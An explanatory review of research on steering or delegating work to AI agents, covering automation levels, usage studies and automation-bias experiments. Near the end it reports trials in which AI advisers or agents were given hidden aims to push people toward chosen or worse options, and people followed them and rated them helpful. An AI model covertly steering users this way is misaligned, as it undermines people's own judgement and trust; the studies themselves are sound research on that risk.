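# Steering AI systems or delegating to them in knowledge work: the evidence on performance, attention and satisfaction

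## What it means to steer an AI system and to delegate to it

Knowledge work is work that produces information or judgement, such as analysis, writing, programming or diagnosis. People who use an AI system for it can steer the system, which means setting the plan, checking intermediate results and correcting course as it works. They can also delegate fully, which means handing over a whole task and accepting the result with at most a check at the end. This choice became practical with the arrival of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search, without a prompt for each step. Engineers and psychologists have studied similar choices in aircraft, control rooms and undersea robots since the 1970s, and most of the vocabulary comes from their research.

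### One market report, produced four ways

An analyst might owe a client a report on the home battery market. The client wants to know how big the market is, who sells in it and whether to enter it, so the report needs sales figures, a forecast and a recommendation. The analyst's name will be on the cover.

The analyst can write the report alone (the solo report). In the advised report, the analyst still does the research and writing but asks an AI system for suggestions, such as a growth forecast, and decides whether to use them. In the steered report, an agent searches, calculates and drafts, but stops at checkpoints so the analyst can approve the outline, review the list of sources, and check the estimate of market size before the agent uses it in a forecast. In the delegated report, the analyst gives the agent the client's question, gets back a thirty-page report, reads it and sends it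 on.

| Version | Who plans | Who executes | Who checks | Who decides what the client gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst |
| Advised | Analyst | Analyst, with AI suggestions | Analyst | Analyst |
| Steered | Analyst | Agent | Analyst, at each checkpoint | Analyst |
| Delegated | Agent | Agent | Analyst, once, at the end | Analyst, at least formally |

The last column barely changes because the phrase "human in the loop" does little to distinguish steering from delegating. It describes any arrangement in which a person must approve, or can change, what an automated system does. The steered and the delegated report both qualify. So would a version in which the analyst clicks "approve" on sixty web searches and never looks at the market-size estimate. That analyst would be interrupted more than any of the others but would have almost no influence on the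 conclusion. Some practitioners now use "human-on-the-loop" for looser supervision. Stack Overflow's *Human input needed* (2026), which invited programmers to take a survey, contrasted this phrase with "human-in-the-loop" and used it to mean someone who oversees a bot while the bot does the driving.

### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale for these arrangements comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people operate remote-controlled vehicles and manipulators on the seabed, and set out ten ways an operator and a computer could share a decision. Later writers condensed their three-page table to something like the list below. The right-hand column adds the market report.

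| Level | What the computer does | Where the market report falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts | Solo |
| 2 | Lists the options | Advised |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advised |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Advised |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Steered, at a checkpoint |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Steered, if checkpoints lapse without an answer |
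| 7 | Carries it out, then tells the person | Steered, between checkpoints; delegated |
| 8 | Carries it out and tells the person only if asked | Delegated, if the working sits in a log that the analyst must open |
| 9 | Carries it out and tells the person only if its own rules call for it | Delegated, if the agent selects what its summary mentions |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person | None of the four: an agent that emails the client directly |

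The steered report and the delegated one each fall on several levels at once. As a whole, each report sits at level 5, because nothing reaches the client until the analyst approves it. But a report contains hundreds of smaller choices, such as which sales figure to trust when two sources disagree, whether leased batteries count as sales, and how far back the trend line should go. The agent makes most of those at level 7 or above. A single level therefore means little unless it is clear which decision it describes.

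In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed part of this problem by splitting a task into four stages and rating each one separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. For the market report, gathering means finding company filings and sales data, and analysis turns them into a market size and a forecast. The choice is between "enter" and "stay out", and the action is writing that up and sending it. In the advised report, the AI system contributes to the analysis and perhaps to the choice, while the analyst does everything else. In the steered report, gathering and analysis are heavily automated, with the analyst's approval in between, and the analyst makes the choice. Under full delegation, gathering, analysis and the choice are all highly automated, and only the final click on "send" is manual. Researchers use "degree of automation"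 to cover both how many stages a system handles and how independently it works in each.

Knowledge work doesn't divide into the four stages as neatly as flying does. When an agent drafts the section on competitors, it gathers information, analyses it and makes choices while writing a single paragraph, and the reader sees only the finished text.

### Supervision as a set of tasks

Levels and stages describe what the machine does, while a separate line of research describes what is left for the person. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy defined supervisory control as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan divided this activity into five functions: planning (working out goals, constraints and a strategy), teaching (turning the plan into instructions the machine can execute),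 monitoring, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the episode. When intervening, the person either gives new instructions or takes direct control.

A robot arm at MIT in the late 1970s shows the functions in their original form. To have the arm unscrew a nut, the operator moved it to the right positions, recorded them, and built a short program using dedicated buttons for gripping, turning, pulling, and repeating if the nut still resisted. The operator then watched the program run and could take back control at once by pulling the control stick.

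*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 19 experienced developers who each spent about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects, using their usual coding agents, and then drew a diagram of how they supervised them. Planning and teaching, which are separate in Sheridan's framework, had merged, since a plan in ordinary language is already an instruction the agent can follow. Developers taught the agent again only to correct it. Monitoring had split. While the agent worked, developers sometimes read its reasoning, but often they simply waited, which could mean starting another agent on another task or watching YouTube. Once the agent had finished, they reviewed its work by reading the changes, running the tests and trying out the feature. If something was wrong, they either told the agent or fixed it by hand. What they learned often went into files of standing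 instructions for the agent to read next time. Participants had seen Sheridan's framework before they drew their diagrams, so some of the resemblance to it comes from the study's design. The differences are more informative, especially the waiting and the separate review.

So the analyst can steer the AI without watching it constantly. They may spend an hour on the report's plan, then forty minutes on another client's work, then half an hour on the report's market-size estimate.

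### How people divide the work now

The largest body of evidence on agents comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent it studied, Claude Code. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and classify them as planning or execution. Planning decisions set the goal, the approach and the standard for calling the work finished. Execution decisions settle the details, such as the wording of the code, which files to work on and which commands to run. The model then attributed each decision to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, and the agent made about 80% of the execution decisions.

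That resembles the steered report, though with few stops. A typical session had about four turns, and the agent responded to each prompt with around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. It took about eight actions per prompt when people kept more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

People who knew their subject delegated more at a time. In sessions that the model rated as expert, the agent took about 12 actions and wrote 3,200 words per prompt, against five actions and 600 words for novices. A precise instruction lets the agent do more before anyone needs to check its work, so steering and delegating are not simply opposites. Better-informed users also got better results. With the kind of work, its estimated value and several other factors held constant, novice sessions ended in verified success (hard evidence such as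 passing tests) 15% of the time, and sessions rated intermediate or higher 28–33% of the time. But the model judged expertise by acts of steering: how precisely people framed directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The study may therefore have measured the benefits of steering well as much as those of knowing the field.

The 70% figure comes from counting decisions, so choosing a project's goal can count as much as choosing a file format. Anthropic also left out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity and presumably where full delegation is most common. Most sessions were about software, although writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions over the seven months.

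A study of ordinary chat found a similar pattern using a different measure. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026, excluding Anthropic's agent products. It rated human agency on a five-point scale from the AI acting alone to complete human control. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations. Only 18.2% fell into the two most AI-driven categories, but the share varied widely by task: 58.7% for making slide decks, 42.9% for spreadsheets and 4.9% for personal medical guidance.

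"Led" is a broad term here. Shao and colleagues found that requests in the same conversations were mostly vague and that people seldom broke work into steps. They describe this pattern as closer to autonomous delegation than to step-by-step management. People exercised control after they received the output, and significant reworking was the most common response at every level of stakes. Direct use without changes fell from 21% for trivial tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones.

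These percentages depend on how a model labels each transcript. The Stanford team tuned each of its questions on ten public conversations until the model's labels matched the team's. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, which describes the programme behind the study, acknowledges that some questions that worked on the public data produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The percentages also depend on how the categories are defined. PPC Land reported that, by the categories of Anthropic's Economic Index, 53% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 were collaborative, well below the 72% for the same product a few months earlier.

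Surveys avoid relying on a model's interpretation, but they depend on people's memory of what they did. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July Ipsos survey about ten common tasks, based on a probability sample of 1,106 employed US adults. One in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. But AI usually did only part of a task. Among people who design software, 10% had given all or nearly all of that work to AI, and the figure was below 7% for each of the other nine tasks. Respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. They used only 6% without any changes, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%.

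This seems to conflict with the reworking in the Stanford data, but the two datasets cover different populations and use different measures, one based on transcripts and the other on recall. Neither measures checking, since an analyst can spend an hour verifying a forecast and change nothing, or rewrite three paragraphs for tone without opening a source.

Programmers report keeping agents under fairly tight control. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. Some 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. The sample is probably not representative. Our World in Data cautions that respondents to Stack Overflow's annual survey choose to take part and hear of it mainly through the site's own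 channels, and this survey also recruited through the company's blog. Requiring approval for system changes restricts what an agent can do, but people may still approve a change without examining the analysis that led to the request.

### What carries over from cockpits and control rooms

Much of the older research on supervising automation concerns pilots and plant operators, and the models above do not always fit even them. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the automation researcher David Kaber, agreed that models of levels and stages may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions often differ from what is observed in practice. The scales are useful for describing how two arrangements differ, but less useful for predicting which will work better.

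In aviation the central difficulty is timing. Barshi describes a continuing struggle, since the first advanced cockpit automation, to get from "on the loop" to "in the loop" soon enough, and cites Dekker and Woods's description of automation that is "strong, silent, and wrong". A pilot may have seconds to work out what the aircraft is doing, while an analyst reviewing an agent's draft may have days. The analyst can reread the text, open the sources, or discard the draft and run the agent again. This should reduce the out-of-the-loop problem, in which someone who has been monitoring a system is less able to notice its failure and take over. It helps much less when an agent can send messages, delete files or spend money.

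In other respects the analyst is worse off than the pilot. An altimeter gives the pilot a reading that doesn't depend on the autopilot's plan, but a market report has no equivalent. If the agent has counted leased batteries twice, the estimate on page four and the recommendation based on it on page twenty-eight read as smoothly as correct ones. Agents also produce a lot of text. A typical Claude Code session produces 2,400 words per prompt, which would take about ten minutes to read. Long, fluent output gives people a reason to skim, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself.

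People's attention has also shifted toward reviewing finished work. In 30 Reddit threads about coding agents, Park and colleagues tagged 366 passages on reviewing finished work and 73 on monitoring work in progress. The threads were chosen for being rich in talk about supervision, and the counts measure what developers discuss, not how they spend their time. Still, the counts suggest that experiments on people judging a finished recommendation will apply to knowledge work more directly than experiments on people watching a display for a rare signal. The exception is an agent that stops every minute or two to ask for permission, because supervising it is much like watching the display.

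## Automation bias and the checking of AI output

Checking a finished piece of AI work involves several decisions, and the person can miss an error at any of them. Suppose the agent working on the home battery report estimates that the market is worth $4 billion a year. The analyst first decides whether to look for other evidence. If they do, they might open the company filings behind the estimate or compare it with a trade association's figure. They then weigh what they found against the agent's estimate and decide whether to change it.

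A commission error means following an automated system's wrong advice. The analyst makes one by using an estimate in which the agent counted leased batteries twice. They may never have opened the filings, or they may have seen a lower total there and assumed the agent had information they lacked. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the agent might read a filing in which the largest seller restates its sales, but leave the restatement out of the draft. An analyst who verified every line of the draft could avoid all commission errors and still miss the restatement, because no line mentions it.

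People can also change an answer that was right. Whenever the agent does give an answer, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Analyst keeps the agent's figure | Analyst changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's figure is right | Sound reliance | Overcorrection |
| Agent's figure is wrong | Commission error | Error caught |

Automation bias concerns how a person reaches an answer, whether or not the answer is right. An analyst who accepts an AI system's estimate without thinking shows the bias even when the estimate is correct. An analyst who studies the filings for an hour and still misjudges them has made an error without showing the bias. Most experiments record only whether the final answer was wrong, so they measure errors better than the bias itself.

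### The cockpit experiments

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put 25 commercial pilots in a simulator of a "glass cockpit", where screens and computers replace most of the dials. The automation sometimes failed without warning, and the pilots missed about 55% of these failures. Once, it falsely reported an engine fire, and all the pilots shut the engine down, although other instruments gave no sign of a fire. Afterwards, pilots tended to remember confirming signs that the simulator had never shown.

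Every pilot flew with automation, so the study could not show how many failures a pilot would have missed without it. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that added this comparison, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 such events. Half the students also had an on-screen aid that announced events and said which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

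Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, or 2.44 on average, compared with 3% for students without it. (The report's text gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but its average works out to 59%.) When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

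Yet the aided group did better overall. The averages break down like this:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gained about eleven correct responses and lost about six, a figure found by subtracting the other averages from the total. If all events matter equally, the students were better off with the aid, despite the errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the result as grounds for alarm about modern cockpit design, which would follow if the six failures were the events that crash aircraft.

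Skitka ran the task again with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, in which the second person shared responsibility for watching the instruments. Across the whole study, people missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure.

### Why people stop looking

The effort of checking seems to explain part of why people defer to automation, but not all of it. The medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when checking is harder, which fits this explanation. But the students deferred even though they could check a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge on the same screen.

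Another explanation is that people treat the system as an authority, or at least as responsible for that part of the job. Students who made more errors in the 1999 experiment were more likely to agree that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. This explanation would also fit the result for pairs, since each person can leave the watching to the other. But these students followed the aid even though they knew the gauges never failed and thought the aid was right only about 82% of the time. It was actually right 94% of the time.

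A third possibility is that people's attention is elsewhere. In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey used attention to link automation bias to separate research on complacency, which means monitoring an automated process less closely than it needs. In the complacency experiments, people watched an automated system while doing other tasks by hand, and they missed its failures mainly when those tasks kept them busy. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias has much the same source. People give less attention to the raw evidence when the system is reliable, their workload is heavy or they tend to be trusting. Skipping the evidence usually has no bad result, so they become more willing to skip it again, though noticing a failure makes them less willing.

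On this account, people can make a commission error even after looking at the gauge, because they don't take in that it contradicts the instruction. An analyst might likewise open the right filing, scroll past the table of leased units and come away reassured. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and instructions do not reliably prevent them.

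The 1999 experiment only partly fits this account. Students with the aid found the session just as difficult as students without it, and they tracked the moving target no better, so any attention the aid freed did not improve their tracking.

The feedback that corrects overreliance may also be weaker in knowledge work than in a cockpit. A pilot who misses a failure often finds out within minutes. If the client never discovers the double-counted leases, the analyst learns only that skipping the filings saved an afternoon.

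One explanation may not cover every case. Alberdi (2009) objected that the term "over-reliance" is misleading because it suggests that people trust too much and need training or stricter procedures. Several mechanisms can produce an omission error with an alerting system, and training addresses only some of them. A reviewer might miss an unflagged error because they stopped looking, or because the error was hard to see and the system missed it for the same reason.

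### Wrong advice in medicine

Doctors have used computerised advice for decades, and researchers have often tested what happens when it is wrong. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed this work in 2012, screening 13,821 papers and including 74, some from outside medicine. In the clinical results they could pool, wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%) compared with no advice. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians got 20% of cases wrong unaided, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%.

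The same researchers later asked general practitioners to prescribe for hypothetical patients before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice led them to correct a wrong prescription in 13.1% of cases and to replace a right one with a wrong one in 5.2%. As with the students' aid, the gains outweighed the losses. The doctors' first answers in this experiment make it possible to tell which prescriptions the advice improved and which it made worse.

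*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants they did not need.

Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects in an experiment on mammograms. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls their result the clearest estimate available. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

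| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but very experienced readers still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The drop may overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because right suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column above what these radiologists would have managed alone. Also, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which made the invented product much worse than one a hospital would be likely to keep.

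*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, so they should have been ready for errors. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

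These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors given error-free recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval roughly 8 to 20). They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Using the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group did so. The averages include three cases with sound recommendations, so the loss on the three flawed ones was presumably larger than 14 points.

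The trial shows that doctors do worse with bad advice than with perfect advice, which would be true of anyone who uses advice at all. Because it had no group working without AI, it can't show that these doctors would have done better without advice.

### Checking figures and grades

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when correcting the AI takes more work than accepting its answer, using a task close to the analyst's. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a claim about it, for example that a company's Scope 3 emissions in 2020 were 533 tonnes. The workers marked each claim correct or incorrect, and about half of them also had to find and type in the right value when they marked a claim incorrect. The researchers had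 written the claims themselves to control the errors. Each worker saw ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with wrong claims.

Workers who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures, as the effort explanation predicts, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and there was no difference in a model that controlled for workers' characteristics. The paper's abstract stresses the reduced engagement and the wrong figures accepted, but omits the drop in right figures rejected. The extra work made people readier to accept any figure, without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. The same shift could do serious damage in a job where accepting a wrong figure is far more harmful than rejecting a right one.

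The type of error made a much bigger difference. Workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented values and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the mistake required understanding the rules about what counts as an emission, they caught only 31%, less than the half they would have caught by guessing yes or no. In another table the AI's figure was right, but seeing why required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Deference to the AI can't explain this, since most workers rejected a correct answer. They lacked the knowledge to judge it. Counting leased batteries as sales is also a mistake of definition, the kind these workers mostly missed.

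A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, so lack of motivation was probably not the main problem, although the bonus was only £0.75. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey's loop suggests that early failures would make workers more careful. But nobody told the workers which suggestions were wrong, so those who missed the early errors had no failure to learn from.

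Beck and colleagues also found that workers with more negative attitudes to AI were more accurate because they let fewer wrong figures through, although they rejected more correct ones. Fewer than half the workers had answered the attitude survey, and this comparison was not randomised. The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from seeing an AI's answer first.

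*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment that removed most of the difficulty from checking. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were right. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was harsh. For others, one answer was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The grade was labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then entered their own grade.

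The harsh grade was three points from the fair one. Teachers' final grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade when the label named a colleague and 1.59 when it named an AI. After adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, which the paper reports as a 22% wider gap. This percentage describes how much of the error remained and does not directly measure how many teachers failed to correct it. For the lenient grade, the label made no detectable difference (1.93 points for a colleague, 1.81 for an AI). That estimate is imprecise, although a combined analysis found that the AI label mattered more when the grade was harsh.

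Even with the right answers already marked, teachers left about half of the harsh error in place, whoever they were told had made it. Most of that looks like anchoring, the pull of any number that people see before forming their own judgement. The AI label added only a few tenths of a point to the error left uncorrected.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou offered an explanation for why an AI's harshness in particular would carry weight: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The study's statistical analysis attributes most of the effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was. However, the teachers rated ability after grading, and in both scenarios they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, which is hard to reconcile with deferring to it for its competence. The deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate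 degrees or felt confident with technology, though differences between some of these groups are within the margin of error.

### Telling bias from sensible reliance

Much of this behaviour could be reasonable. Checking takes time, and anyone who checks everything from a nearly perfect system wastes most of that time. A check is worth making when

*p × d × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would catch the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. Suppose 5% of the agent's figures are wrong, and half an hour with the filings would catch 80% of those errors. The check then pays only if an undetected error would cost the equivalent of more than 12.5 hours' work. A wrong founding date for a minor competitor costs nothing like that. A wrong market size could cost far more, since the forecast and the recommendation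 both depend on it.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki similarly argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because someone who samples a display at the best possible rate will still miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and compare that with how often they did.

The students' results give this objection some support. With the aid, they made about 0.13 more correct responses for each event it handled properly and about 0.5 fewer for each event it got wrong or missed. If those rates held, the aid would have improved their overall performance as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five, and it failed on 12 in 100. Still, the students could have done better by glancing at the gauges before following the aid. Skipping the glance is hard to justify as a way to save effort when it took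 so little, though the tracking task also needed their visual attention. The teachers had less of an excuse, because they only had to count the right answers on a list and had nothing else to watch.

They also had little at stake, because the student was hypothetical and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. In many experiments *L* is close to zero for the participant, so not checking is a sensible choice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, a 2025 review of research on AI explanations, offers some evidence that low stakes inflate the results. Five of the studies that found automation bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Three that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker bias, and the four that found none all used experts on suitable tasks. This pattern should be treated with some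 caution, because the radiologists showed automation bias and they were also experts reading the kind of image they read at work.

To separate bias from sensible reliance, a study needs to measure what people would have decided without the system, using either an unaided group or answers given before the advice arrives. It needs to include both right and wrong advice, in roughly the proportion people meet at work, and to count both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Ideally it would also record which evidence people opened. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals that included an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below that baseline, while right advice raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a probability can rarely rise that much).

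Even then, people might defer to an AI because they believe, perhaps correctly, that it is more accurate than they are. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care doctors descriptions of patients with possible urinary tract infections, and recorded each doctor's diagnosis and treatment before and after a test signal. They presented the signal as either an AI prediction or the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. Its accuracy was the same in both cases, so accuracy could not explain any difference in how far doctors moved towards each. The teacher experiment held the grade constant in the same way, but it did not tell teachers how accurate either grader usually was.

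Studies that measure both over-reliance and under-reliance on advice often find that people use good advice too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with professional radiologists, found that AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's reading and their own information as independent, although the two can overlap. Someone who does this becomes too confident when the AI agrees with them and gives its reading too little weight when it disagrees, so the same person can rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

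The 2024 trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* supports the same conclusion for language models. Fifty physicians worked through diagnostic cases, and those who could use a language model did not do significantly better than those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it. Some physicians with access may have rejected the model's good answers, and others may never have asked the questions that would have produced them.

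For this reason, *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop judging clinical AI mainly by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, because these measures often fail to capture when the AI is useful to a clinician. A fall in reliance is an improvement only if people's acceptance of wrong answers has fallen faster than their acceptance of right ones, and measuring that requires knowing which answers are right. The experimenters knew this for the gauges, the mammograms and the grades, and an analyst could in principle work it out for the market-size estimate, but nobody has a correct answer to check against on whether the client should enter the market.

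## Who makes the judgement calls when an expert works with an agent

Whether to enter the home battery market is a judgement call because two competent analysts could read the same evidence and reach different, defensible answers. The report also contains smaller judgement calls. If sales grew slowly for eight years and then doubled in two, an analyst could have good reasons to forecast from all ten years or from only the last two.

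Experiments that count errors can't measure deference on judgement calls. If an agent suggests using a ten-year trend and the analyst accepts, researchers have no commission error to count, because the advice wasn't wrong. The analyst's agreement doesn't prove deference either, since they might have picked ten years anyway.

Researchers can get round this problem by randomising what the AI favours. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each analyst's agent favours ten years or two. Analysts who make up their own minds will choose ten years about equally often whichever option their agent favours. If the two groups of analysts differ in their choices by more than chance would explain, the agents caused the difference. This difference measures how much the agents influenced the analysts, but not whether the influence was good or bad.

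In other recent experiments on AI advice, researchers could measure harm because they knew which answer was better. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say “I don't know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know" and were right about a third as often as without it. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisers the hidden aim of promoting an option the researchers had designed to be worse. The odds of preferring a worse option rose roughly five- to eightfold, yet 76–87% of participants called these advisers helpful.

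### Five decisions and five coin flips

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin randomised which way the agent leaned. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. Working with Claude Code for about an hour, the analysts estimated how much the service had raised productivity and recommended either extending it to every farm or ending it. The board wanted a gain of about 3–4% to justify extending it, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

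The task involved four analytical decisions and the final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for recorded differences between them | Compare how each group changed over time (difference-in-differences) |
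| Which farms the estimate covers | Those enrolled in the service | The full membership |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

A separate coin flip for each analyst and each decision determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to give way if the data clearly supported the other option.

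Each option is defensible. For example, farms chose whether to enrol, so the enrolled farms may have been better run from the start. Difference-in-differences removes any advantage that stays constant over time, but assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Adjusting for recorded differences avoids that assumption, but can miss anything the cooperative didn't record, such as the farmer's skill as a manager.

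Some of these choices, such as the weighting, can reverse the recommendation without anyone making a mistake. As an invented example, suppose the cooperative has 90 small farms, which gain 6% from the service, and 10 large ones, which gain 1% but grow 70% of the crop.

| Weighting | Calculation | Estimated gain | Against a 3–4% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every farm equally | 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 1% | 5.5% | Extend |
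| By production | 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 1% | 2.5% | End |

An estimate that weights every farm equally describes the average member farm, and one that weights farms by production describes the cooperative's output as a whole. An agent that persuades the analyst to weight by production has largely determined the recommendation before anyone discusses it.

### How far the analysts followed

The analysts took the option their agent favoured on 86% of the four analytical decisions, against the 50% expected by chance. Some of those matches were coincidence, since the agent would sometimes argue for what the analyst would have chosen anyway. If the agent's leaning settled a share *s* of the decisions and made no difference to the rest, the analysts would match it on

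*s + (1 − s)/2*

of them. Setting this equal to 86% gives *s* = 72%. The trial's own estimate is the same: analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent leaned towards it than when it leaned the other way.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent gave its view before the analyst did on 77% of decisions. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

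Analysts who had already taken a side were only slightly harder to sway. When the agent disagreed with them, they switched sides 60% of the time. That was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed, which implies that about 7% switched without being contradicted. Some of those who switched may have heard a good argument they hadn't considered, and others may simply have gone along, but the trial can't show which.

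The agent's leaning had a smaller and less certain direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it (p = 0.069, so a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time if the leaning had no effect). This estimate is based on much less data, because each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation. The agent's leaning also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend something that contradicted their own estimate, but that result was inconclusive too (p = 0.110).

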